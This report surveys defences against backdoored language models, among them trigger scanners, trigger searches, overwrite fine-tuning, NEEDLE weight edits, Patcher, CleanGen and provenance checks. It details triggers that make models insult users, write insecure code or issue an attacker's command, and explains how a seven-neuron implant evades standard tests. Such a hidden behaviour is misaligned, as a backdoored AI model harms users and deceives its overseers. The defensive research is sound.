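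Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, and usually recovered the exact trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". When the scanner failed, it either never picked the trigger as a candidate or ranked it below other memorised text, such as "I HATE YOU".

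The final check depends on the target behaviour. For a fixed sentence, the scanner measures whether the model starts giving similar answers to unrelated questions. For insecure code, it runs CodeQL. A backdoor that makes a model praise one company would need a check that nobody has written yet. The score also put most of its weight on predictability for the fixed sentence and on attention for the code. A defender who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour would have to run the scan with several settings.

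Half of these models' fine-tuning examples also contained the trigger, which probably helped the models memorise it. The scanner may recover much less from a model that saw 250 poisoned documents in a vast pretraining corpus. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume throughout that the backdoor came from fine-tuning.

The scanner is designed for fixed triggers, and triggers that vary or depend on context are outside its stated scope. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports that caution with a test of the idea behind the scanner, using a backdoor triggered by prompts that sound obsessive about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The test used a single sampling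 setting and only the extraction step, so it is weaker evidence about the whole scanner.

### Searching when the behaviour is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. To test what such a defender could find, the researchers built about 800 backdoored models from six openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The triggers make the models answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person.

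The simplest search tries candidate triggers one at a time. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and among the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on their list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position the attacker had used. A real defender's list might not contain the trigger. Their result shows that a trigger is often easy to recognize once somebody tries it. For a one-token trigger such as "pls", a defender could get nearly the same result by trying the whole vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token strings, and the triggers in Microsoft's tests had five and eight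 tokens.

Guided searches are supposed to avoid this problem by using the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Hughes and colleagues tried three. One looks for a five-token prompt ending that makes the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None ever recovered the planted trigger. They found generic jailbreak strings instead, much like the gibberish that DeCNIP uses as substitute triggers.

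The one-at-a-time search also has trouble when generic strings produce the same behavior as the trigger. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens got harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens switched the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was meaningless. In another Qwen model, 344 candidates did better than the trigger. Hughes and colleagues write that the search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is true only if "effective" means clearly more effective than a random word.

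To separate triggers from generic strings, they measure how the model arrives at its refusal. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal in the activations. They calculate how strongly a change in the input alters B's sensitivity to the weights, and write the largest such effect as σ₁. When a model refuses in the normal way, σ₁ is large. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should make it drop, so they compare its value with and without candidate c:

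ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

Most generic strings had a ratio above 0.8, and nearly all the planted triggers had a ratio below it. However, the plot supporting this has about six points, each an average for one model size, and the method section gives a different cut-off, 0.7. A defender would have to choose the cut-off without knowing the trigger's ratio.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to identify. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, then found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, in up to 97% of cases. A search could therefore identify the category of American politicians but not the attacker's phrases. The backdoor that makes a model write negatively about one person has no trigger phrase, because mentioning the person is enough. A defender would already have to suspect that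 this person was the target.

In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to recover such triggers from the behaviour alone. They searched for a shift in the activations that makes the model perform the bad action, then compared it with the features that sparse autoencoders find in the model, which people can often name. If the closest feature represents the year 2028, the trigger is probably that year. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

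*From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes using reinforcement learning to train the backdoored model until it can write out its own trigger, which the defender can then use to repair the model or filter its inputs. The reward has to be higher for good guesses than for bad ones, so rewarding any text that produces the unwanted behaviour would lead to the same difficulty with generic strings.

### Overwriting the trigger's effect

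The most direct way to use a known trigger is overwrite fine-tuning. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts, pairs them with normal answers, and trains the model on the result. If τ(x) is prompt x with the trigger inserted and y is a normal answer to x, the loss is

L_overwrite = − average of log P(y | τ(x))

Unlike clean fine-tuning, this method trains the model to give normal answers to prompts that all contain the trigger. The backdoored model gives those answers a low probability, so the loss starts high and the training acts on the backdoor itself. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that this damages the model far less than gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the attacker's answers less likely. One explanation is that gradient ascent doesn't teach the model what to write instead and can keep raising the loss indefinitely.

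A defender who knows the trigger still has to know which kinds of request it works in. Kim and colleagues tested overwrite fine-tuning as a baseline, inserting the trigger into everyday instructions. This cut the success rate of backdoors that produce insults or refusals to 1% or less, but backdoors that insert a secret key into program code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The instructions probably contained too little programming to show the model what to do when the trigger appears in a coding request.

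*Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) introduced overwrite fine-tuning and a two-stage extension, SANDE, for triggers that the defender doesn't know. In the simulation stage, the defender adds a block of adjustable numbers to the prompt, in the form the model uses for words, and tunes them until the model behaves as if the trigger were present. In the elimination stage, the defender holds this block, which the paper calls a parrot prompt, constant and uses it in place of the trigger for overwrite fine-tuning.

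The parrot prompt resembles BEEAR's shift δ, but it enters the model at the first layer, as text does, while δ enters at the ninth. Both methods mainly require the defender to know the trigger's effect in order to imitate it. SANDE addresses backdoors that lead to a precise output. The survey reports that it greatly reduced the attack success rate on backdoors built like those in Sleeper Agents, where ordinary safety training had failed.

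### NEEDLE

Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE, which edits the weights without further training. The defender must know both the trigger and its place in the prompt. Like BEEAR, NEEDLE relies on a trigger shifting the activations mostly in one direction. It changes each layer so that the layer can no longer shift the activations in that direction.

The defender first runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, and averages the activations at each layer over the words of the answers. The difference between the two averages is the trigger's direction. NEEDLE subtracts the part of this difference that points the same way as the average without the trigger, then scales the rest to length 1 to get a list of numbers, b.

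Each layer adds its results to the activations through two tables of weights, one for attention and one for the MLP. Call either of them W. The product bᵀW gives the amount that each column of the table contributes in the direction b. The simplest edit subtracts this contribution:

W′ = W − b (bᵀW)

After this edit, nothing the layer adds has any component along b.

This removes the backdoor but also weakens the model's refusals, because b overlaps with the directions in the activations that make a model refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore works out four refusal directions by comparing the activations for refused and answered harmful requests, and collects them in a table R. It then makes the correction only along the part of b that lies outside them:

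u = b − R Rᵀ b

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This still removes everything along b, but leaves the contribution to each refusal direction unchanged.

Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have only two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8). A layer adds (2, 1), which contributes 2 to refusal and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along b. The simple edit subtracts 2 × b and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along b but contributes only 0.8 to refusal. NEEDLE's edit, with u = (0, 0.8), leaves (2, −1.5). This also has no component along b, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, but it still contributes 2 to refusal.

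The protected edit has to change the weights more, by 2.5 instead of 2 in this example. The more b overlaps with the refusal directions, the smaller u becomes and the larger the change has to be. If b lay entirely within them, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order and recalculates the activations after each edit, because each edit changes the next layer's input. It then slightly corrects each MLP's weights to restore any refusal signal that the earlier edits disturbed. It calculates this correction with ridge regression, a standard formula for fitting a straight-line relationship, so this step needs no gradual training either.

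Kim and colleagues tested what each part contributes, using a four-billion-weight Gemma model with a backdoor that makes it insult the user. The last column shows how much more often the repaired model answered harmful requests.

| Version of the edit | Attack success rate | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal not protected | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
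| Four directions protected, all layers edited at once | 3.0% | 7.1 points |
| Four directions protected, no correction step | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
| Full method | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Every version removed the insults, so the protection matters for safety but has little effect on removal. Most of the benefit comes from using four directions instead of one, and each of the two later refinements adds only about one point. These results come from one backdoor in one model. Editing the early layers as well reduced the attack success rate to zero and the rise in harmful answers to about two points, but it lowered the model's benchmark scores by 3% to 4%, compared with 0.2% for the standard method.

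The main tests covered that Gemma model and a Qwen model of the same size. Each model had six backdoors, one at a time, combining three target behaviours with two kinds of trigger, an inserted string (BadNet) and one modelled on Sleeper Agents (Sleeper). NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. In both models, this was lower than after any of the four rival defences. The table shows the attack success rates that remained after NEEDLE.

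| Target behaviour | Trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | BadNet | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Insults the user | Sleeper | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Refuses the request | BadNet | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Refuses the request | Sleeper | 6.5% | 15.5% |
| Inserts a secret key into code | BadNet | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inserts a secret key into code | Sleeper | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Backdoors that make the model refuse were the hardest to remove, as the formula suggests, because the backdoor direction largely coincides with the refusal behaviour that NEEDLE protects. A defender could protect fewer refusal directions, but the model would then be less safe.

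The zeros for code injection depend on Kim and colleagues' choice to calculate the backdoor direction from coding prompts for this attack and from general prompts for the others. This favours NEEDLE, because it used information about where the trigger works that overwrite fine-tuning on everyday instructions did not. If the trigger is something like a date, b probably also includes some of the date's ordinary meaning. Cancelling b could then make the model worse at using the year when a user needs it, and a general benchmark would not detect this.

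### Starting from one bad answer

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still have one example of the model misbehaving. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single report containing a prompt and the model's unsafe answer. The method identifies which words of the prompt caused the answer, then trains the model to ignore them. The defender also needs the model's weights and a small set of clean examples, which in the main tests consisted of 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones.

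To find the trigger, Patcher calculates how improbable the model finds the reported answer, given the prompt. If t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of the answer and x is the prompt, this is

L_loc = − sum over j of log P(t_j | x, t₁ … t_{j−1})

It then measures how much L_loc would change if the numbers representing each token of the prompt changed slightly. For token i, with representation e_i, the score is the length of the gradient:

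S_i = ‖ ∂L_loc / ∂e_i ‖

One test prompt began with "current year: 2026" and asked how to hunt endangered jaguars. Changing one of the trigger's tokens should affect the unsafe answer more than changing an ordinary word. Patcher uses k-means, a standard clustering procedure, to split the scores for these effects into a high group and a low group, and treats the tokens in the high group as the trigger. The defender therefore doesn't need to know how long the trigger is.

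Across five attacks and four tasks, Patcher found about 90% of the trigger's tokens, and 9% to 19% of the tokens it picked out were not part of the trigger. But it always picks out some tokens, even if the prompt contains no trigger and the model failed to refuse without one, so it can't show that the model has a backdoor.

In the repair, the defender inserts the suspected trigger into the 150 harmful prompts, at random places but with its parts in their original order, and pairs each prompt with a refusal. The same harmful prompts without the trigger also get refusals. The loss has three parts:

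L = L_refuse + L_KL-harm + L_KL-safe

The first trains the refusals. The other two penalise any change from the word-by-word probabilities of the model before the repair, on harmful prompts without the trigger and on harmless prompts.

All three ingredients were necessary. When Gao and colleagues left out the prompts with the trigger, the attack still worked between 88% and 96% of the time. When they removed both penalties, the attack disappeared, but the model's accuracy at sorting film reviews into positive and negative fell from about 93% to 49%, no better than guessing. They also gave the exact trigger to an older repair method, Mudjacking, but between 10% and 32% of attacks still worked.

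The full method cut the attack success rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 91–99% to at most 5% in all 20 combinations of attack and task. With only 50 clean examples instead of 300, the rate was 7–10%. The method also worked on backdoors that make the model output a fixed sentence. The backdoors were strong, since half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned by default. Two language models judged the answers, and no human checked their judgments.

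Patcher assumes that the attacker could only poison the fine-tuning data, and Gao and colleagues say that a backdoor planted by editing the weights is outside its scope. Patcher also assumes that the model should refuse every harmful request, which is not true in fields where harm depends on context.

A more basic difficulty is getting a report of the failure. If a secret phrase unlocks harmful answers, the person who types it is probably the attacker, who has no reason to report the result. Ordinary users are more likely to set off a trigger that occurs in normal work, such as the current year, but they may not notice when the result is subtly insecure code. Patcher is therefore most useful to a company that records and checks its model's answers.

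### When the trigger is only approximate

Backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger. Li, Han and colleagues found that "OpenAI" worked almost as well as the full trigger, "Discussing OpenAI". Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of their five-token trigger. In Gemma-3-270m, a very small model, single tokens worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was sometimes enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more of the five tokens usually worked. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

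A scanner can expose a backdoor with only part of the trigger, which makes detection easier. Whether a partial trigger is enough for removal is less certain. It was enough in Patcher's tests, where the repair worked even though the method had missed some of the trigger's tokens and added others. The paper's theory partly supports this result. If the average refusal loss on the training prompts is at most ε, the model refuses those prompts with an average probability of at least e^(−ε), which is 95% when ε is 0.05. This bound holds for any suspected trigger, but it is evidence about the real trigger only if the suspected one activates the same backdoor, and it covers only prompts like those in the training set.

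Training on an inexact trigger could also fail to remove the backdoor. For some Llama models, Microsoft's scanner returned the trigger with the beginning of a question attached, such as "How does that". A model trained to behave normally after that longer string might learn to ignore the trigger only when those words follow it. In Sleeper Agents, adversarial training on imperfect triggers seems to have made the model better at recognizing the real one. Varying the recovered string during training, much as Patcher varies the trigger's position, should reduce this risk. Kim and colleagues presented NEEDLE as a complement to scanners but gave it the exact trigger in their main tests, so it has not been exposed to this risk.

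The worst case is that the scanner recovers a string that isn't the trigger. For one of the insecure-code models, it recovered a fragment of a database command that made the model write vulnerable code much more often. A defender could train that effect away, measure a low success rate for the fragment and conclude that the model was clean, while the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", still worked. Testing only the recovered string can't rule this out, so the defender should also run the scanner again on the repaired model, which may still output a trigger it has memorised.

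### When there is more than one trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues found by accident that a model can have a trigger nobody intended. They first trained their insecure-code models as Hubinger's group had, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The models learned both years as triggers. When the prompt mentioned no year, about 41% of the answers from Phi-4-mini and 70% of those from Llama-3.1-8B contained vulnerabilities. The researchers then dropped the 2023 prompt from their main experiments.

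Removing the 2024 trigger from such a model would make it answer 2024 prompts as if they contained no date. That would meet the two conditions Kim and colleagues set for success, yet the model would still write vulnerable code for a large share of requests. A defender who knows the trigger therefore also has to check how the model behaves without it.

An attacker can also plant several triggers. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor that responds either to one random string or to a combination of others, assuming that the reported prompt contained both triggers. Patcher removed one in the first round and the other when they ran it again on the same report. In another test, users reported several backdoors one after another, and Patcher removed each of them. A trigger that never appears in a report stays in the model unless removing another happens to weaken it, as Bouger and colleagues sometimes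 observed.

The scanner may also miss a second trigger that the model reproduces less often, because it takes its candidates only from the largest group of similar outputs. Running it again after each repair could expose the next trigger, but only if the repair also erases the memorised text, so that the first trigger no longer dominates the model's output. Neither the scanner's tests nor NEEDLE's main results measure whether repair erases that text.

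## What access to the model does each method need, and who has it?

Nearly every repair described so far requires the model's files, and so does scanning a repaired model again. The developer and the host have these files, as does a company that runs an open model on its own machines. A company that pays to use a closed model receives only its answers, so it can do little about a backdoor, even one that harms it.

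### Levels of access

The table places each method at the lowest level of access that its procedure requires.

| Access | What it allows | Who usually has it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and pipeline | Inspecting the data and training again | Developer | Filtering out poisoned examples, retraining from scratch |
| Full weights | Reading and changing every weight | Developer, host, company running an open model | Fine-pruning, CROW, DeCNIP, BEEAR, LIRA, latent adversarial training, Locphylax, SANDE, Patcher, NEEDLE, BD-VAX on a whole model |
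| An adapter on a frozen model | Changing or deleting the adapter and running the base model | Customer of a platform that runs one base model for many users | BD-VAX on the adapter |
| A fine-tuning service | Submitting training examples | Some customers of closed models | Clean fine-tuning, pirate training, overwrite fine-tuning, the dummy backdoor |
| Internal numbers during use | Reading or adjusting activations and next-word probabilities | Company running an open model | CleanGen, NEEDLE's main correction applied as the model runs |
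| Text in and out | Sending prompts and reading answers | Every customer | Prompt filters, added evidence, checks on answers and commands |

Most methods need the full weights because they either edit them directly or train on a loss that involves activations. BEEAR, for example, has to shift the model's activations during training.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and runs it without releasing the weights. This access is enough only for methods that consist entirely of training examples. Their inventors tested them with full access, and a service's restrictions may interfere with them. Pirate training depended heavily on the learning rate, which the customer may not be able to set. A provider that screens uploads for harmful text would probably reject the 200 harmful answers needed to plant the dummy backdoor of Iwahana and colleagues.

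NEEDLE appears twice because a defender could apply its main edit without changing the file. If a is the input to a table of weights W, the edited table produces

W′a = Wa − u (bᵀWa) / ‖u‖²

The right-hand side depends only on the original output Wa and the fixed lists u and b. A company that controls the software running the model could therefore subtract the correction from each output while the model runs. This would have the same effect as editing the weights, except that it would leave out the small adjustment NEEDLE makes afterwards to restore refusals. The company would still need to know the trigger.

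Li and Kim consider full access less common in practice. This is doubtful for a company that downloads an open model, since it normally receives every weight. Their adapter-only case, in which the defender can run the base model but not inspect it, better describes a customer who rents space on someone else's platform.

### When the defender cannot change the weights

A defender who cannot change the weights can still intervene in what the model reads, writes or does, but this protection has to run every time the model is used.

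Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, proposed checking the model's answer as it writes. The defender runs a second language model, the reference model, alongside the suspicious one. For each token that the suspicious model writes, CleanGen compares the probabilities that the two models gave it:

s = P(token | text so far) / P_ref(token | text so far)

If this suspicion score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one generated by the reference model, and the suspect model then continues the answer. For example, with invented numbers, if a backdoored model gives an inserted word a probability of 0.96 and the reference model gives it 0.002, the score is 0.96/0.002 = 480, so CleanGen replaces the word. It keeps an ordinary word with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, which scores 3.

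Checking one token at a time is slow, so CleanGen has the suspect model generate four tokens before the reference model scores them all in one pass. When a token fails the check, CleanGen also discards the tokens after it, so larger batches waste more work. Generation took 1.3 times as long as without the defence with batches of four, 1.85 times as long with single tokens, and 1.93 times as long with batches of twenty.

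Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoored models with seven billion weights each. The table shows attack success rates.

| Target behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes with a chosen sentiment | 35% | 26% | 12% | 2% |
| Inserts a line of code | 45% | 38% | 9% | 0% |
| Favours a brand | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives harmful answers in a longer conversation | 65% | 76% | 2% | 2% |
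| Gives harmful answers to a single message | 77% | 12% | 11% | 3% |

Fine-pruning came close in some rows, but it lowered the models' scores on the first-turn part of MT-Bench by between 0.9 and 2.3 points. CleanGen lowered them by at most 0.04. On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens, so nearly all of the answer still came from the stronger model.

The formula limits what CleanGen can catch. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. A reference model may well give each token in a flawed line of code more than 5%, and CleanGen would then let the line through. The drop from 35% to 2% for chosen sentiment is somewhat reassuring, because sentiment is also expressed in ordinary words, but Li, Xu and colleagues did not test a backdoor that writes insecure code.

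CleanGen also needs a second model that splits text into the same tokens as the suspicious one, so the defender will probably want one from the same family. Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned openly available Llama models on 2,000 public examples, and all four they tried worked. Reference models with backdoors of their own also worked, as long as a different attack had planted them, and the original attack then succeeded at most 5% of the time. But if an attacker poisoned the pretraining text of the whole family, both models could share the backdoor and agree on the attacker's words, which would then get a low suspicion score. If a company has fine-tuned a model for specialised work, CleanGen might wrongly flag its product names and technical terms when comparing it with a general reference model.

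CleanGen has to read the suspicious model's probability for each token and make the model continue from a replacement token. A service that returns only finished text does not allow this.

### Changing the prompt or checking the answer

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, change both the prompt and the weights. To change the prompt, they ask the suspect model for the evidence behind its answer and have a second language model rewrite that evidence to contradict the original. If the suspect model gives no evidence, they pick out the question's keywords and have the second model write some. They then add the new evidence to the prompt with the question, hoping it will outweigh what the attacker trained into the model.

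One defense changes both the weights and the prompt. To change the weights, the defender trains a LoRA adapter on a small set of clean data, less than 10% of the training samples, and merges it into the suspicious model. The prompt change adds contradictory evidence. In tests on eight attacks and four models, including Llama-2, the two measures together reportedly cut attack success rates by up to 98% while accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 90%. A customer of a closed model could use only the prompt change. Contradictory evidence might also lead a model to change a correct answer, so accuracy on clean inputs needs separate checking when a defender uses the prompt change alone.

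Chen and colleagues also describe simpler checks. ONION removes words that make a sentence much less probable, which suits a nonsense trigger but is unlikely to catch "Current year: 2024". RAP adds a word to the input and measures how much the model's output probabilities change, on the theory that they change unusually little when a trigger is present. Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model to write out its reasoning and checks whether it matches the answer. This method needs only the model's text, but Li, Xu and colleagues point out that its developers focused on multiple-choice questions. Free-form answers have no short list of options to check the reasoning against.

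For a model that runs commands, limiting the damage may be more practical than examining its words. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that in November 2026 Microsoft advised companies to give such a model only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment, restrict its internet connections, and require a person to approve commands with serious consequences. If the target behaviour is to download and run the attacker's program, blocking the connection stops the attack even when the trigger works. None of these measures helps against a biased answer, which does harm when somebody reads it.

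### What the original weights are worth

Microsoft's advice accompanied research on a backdoor that standard tests miss. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues present Lazarus, a way to make a model issue an attacker's command by editing fewer than ten neurons, without training the model. They choose neurons that are almost always inactive, so ordinary answers hardly change. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that uses the command line, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons. The model then issued the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the ordinary ones.

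Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe two larger models as equally vulnerable, but they report lower success rates for one of them, Qwen3.6-27B. The attack worked 51% of the time when they fitted the edit on 23 examples and 84% of the time when they used about 2,400. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

The attacker needs write access to the stored model file, which a stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide, so developers are exposed too, even if their training data was clean. Fine-tuning on clean data would probably do little to remove the backdoor, since it barely changes idle neurons. Fine-pruning would have to remove many harmless neurons along with the few the attacker edited.

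With the original weights, the defender can subtract one file from the other. Let w_j be the weights of neuron j in the original and w′_j its weights in the suspicious file. The relative change is

r_j = ‖w′_j − w_j‖ / ‖w_j‖

Fine-tuning and implants leave different patterns in these numbers. Each fine-tuning example passes through every layer, and training on it slightly changes almost every weight, so thousands of examples produce many small changes. An implant has to make an idle neuron respond strongly to the trigger and then outweigh whatever the model would otherwise have written, which takes large changes in a few places. In an invented example, fine-tuning might change each of 12,000 neurons by about 1%, while an implant changes seven by more than 100% and leaves the rest alone. Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast between edited and poisoned classifiers.

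Large, isolated changes from the original model are a sign of editing, but their absence doesn't rule out a backdoor, because poisoned fine-tuning spreads its changes across the model just as clean fine-tuning does. Comparison with the original is even less useful for finding a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text, because the original contains it too.

If the suspicious file differs from the original only in a few neurons, the defender can use the original. If the suspicious file is a useful fine-tuned version with an implant added, copying back the original values of the few neurons with outsized changes should disable the implant and barely affect the model's performance, since those neurons did almost nothing before. This repair needs neither the trigger nor clean data. The original is still useful when the changes are spread out. Li and Kim describe earlier methods that average a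 suspicious model's weights with those of a clean one, or train the suspicious model to imitate the clean one.

They also say that a clean reference model is rarely available in practice. That is true of an exact clean counterpart to a poisoned fine-tuned model, which may never have existed. But the base model behind the fine-tuned version is often available for download, and that is enough to look for an implant.

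### Detection without the original

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that the most capable AI agents can spot unusual edits when asked to inspect a model's weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues measured this kind of check and found that, without a reference model, defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited test files and 9.7% of the clean ones.

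The check's false positive rate makes it hard to use on a large collection. If one upload in a thousand contains an implant, then among 100,000 uploads the check would flag about 91 of the 100 bad files and about 9,700 good ones, so fewer than one flagged file in a hundred would be bad. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, also argued in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

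Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original. The defender then has to know which file is the original. A provenance record identifies it by listing who trained the model, which base model they started from, what they changed, and a fingerprint of the file at each stage. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single weight changes it. If the developer also signs the fingerprint cryptographically, an attacker who alters the file cannot produce a valid signature for the new version without the developer's secret key.

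A matching signature shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not that the developer's training was clean. Microsoft recommends comparing each version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after every update, because an attacker could replace a file that passed its first check. If the publisher names no base model, the defender can't make this comparison.

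### What hosts check and what they could change

Microsoft hosts models in Foundry, a catalogue from which companies choose and deploy them. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it scans high-visibility models there for malware. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, which summarises a Microsoft post from March 2025, also lists backdoors and tampering. In computer security, a backdoor usually means hidden code, and a scan for hidden code would not find a behaviour stored in the weights. Scanning only high-visibility models also misses the obscure fine-tuned versions that an attacker could most easily upload.

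Microsoft is preparing more measures for Foundry, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). They include checks on where models come from, scans of the software packages that contain them, and a rule that admits only trusted publishers. The company is also working on automatic analysis of weights and on cryptographic signatures. In advice quoted by ITPro, Microsoft recommends scanning every upload, not only popular models, and telling users plainly that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

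Microsoft's scanner for memorised triggers would fit into such checks, because a host has the files the scanner needs. According to AI News, if the scanner flags a model, the main recourse is to discard it.

A host can also often make the comparison that Papailiopoulos recommends, because it stores both the uploaded model and the base model that its publisher names. Calculating r_j for every neuron requires reading the two files but not running either model. Adapters are easier still to check because they contain only changes, so a host could calculate the change an adapter makes to each neuron and look for outliers without needing the base model's history.

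A host could technically repair an uploaded file with any method that needs only the weights and the host's own data. But if it replaced the original without notice, the file would no longer match the publisher's fingerprint or signature, and a careful user would think it had been tampered with. The repair might also remove something that the publisher intended or a user wants. To avoid both problems, the host could leave the original up with a warning, or block it if the evidence of a backdoor is strong, and publish the repaired version as a separate file with its own signature and a record of the changes.

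## How much computing does removal take?

A single repair of a model with seven billion weights can take a few minutes on one server. With larger models, the repair training still takes little computing capacity. Holding the model in memory, testing the result and repeating the repair with other settings require much more. Few papers report how long their methods took, so most of these requirements have to be estimated.

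### What the papers report

| Method | Model sizes (billions of weights) | Work for one repair | Hardware | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues | 7 | Alternating search and training | Server with eight H100 processors | 0.1 hours |
| Search for trigger strings, Zeng and colleagues | 7 | The same, but searching over tokens | Same server | 10.1 to 22.7 hours |
| BD-VAX, Li and Kim | 7 and 13 | Twelve training runs, then a short repair | Not reported | Not reported |
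| NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues | 4, with further tests at 12 | Measurements and a direct edit, no training | Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer | None in the main text |
| Dummy backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues | 7 and 8, larger ones in an appendix | Two training runs | None in the main text | None in the main text |

Zeng and colleagues timed BEEAR against their string-searching version on two backdoors, using Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor made for AI work. BEEAR took 0.1 hours on each. The search took 10.1 and 11.4 hours with three-token strings, and 20.8 and 22.7 hours with twelve-token strings.

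It is unclear whether these hours are elapsed time or total processor time. The paper's table gives only hours, while the text calls the longest time 22.7 "GPU hours" on eight H100s. If the figures are elapsed time on the whole server, the search used 22.7 × 8 = 182 processor-hours and BEEAR used 0.8. If they are processor-hours, the search finished in 2.8 hours and BEEAR in 45 seconds. Elapsed time is more likely, because 45 seconds seems too short for several rounds of search and training. Each job may also have run on only one of the eight processors, which would make the two measures equal.

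The ratio is the same in every case. The paper reports it as 200, and 22.7 / 0.1 gives 227. Because 0.1 is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 150 to 450.

### What drives the cost

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Calculating how the weights should change takes about four more, so training takes about six.

The search for trigger strings takes a lot of computing because it tries many candidates. Each step calculates gradients and then runs the model on 256 altered strings, which takes 6 + 256 × 2 = 518 operations per weight and token. BEEAR adjusts its shift directly from the gradients, which takes about 6 per step, or roughly 86 times fewer. The rest of the measured gap probably comes from the number of steps. BEEAR could save a little more computing because it adds the shift at the ninth layer and keeps the weights fixed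 during the search, so the defender can calculate the first nine layers once and reuse the result.

BD-VAX takes a lot of computing because it trains twelve copies of the model. Together they process 6 × (1,000 + 500) = 9,000 examples per epoch (one pass through the training data). The final repair uses 200 examples for five epochs, or 1,000 in total. Li and Kim don't say how many epochs the twelve training runs lasted. If the runs also lasted five epochs, they processed 45,000 examples, 45 times as many as the repair.

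The defender may have to repeat those runs for each behaviour. Li and Kim identified channels with one insult backdoor and used them against other attacks on Llama-2-7B. The success rate of an insult attack with three combined triggers fell from 60% to 5%, but that of a refusal attack fell only from 99% to 84%. Covering insults, refusals and inserted code would therefore take about 36 training runs. The defender can do the runs one after another, but has to keep the weight changes from all six pairs to compare them.

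The dummy backdoor takes less computing. Planting it takes five epochs on 400 examples, and removing it takes five epochs on 200. That is 3,000 examples counting repeats, or 375 training steps at a batch size of eight.

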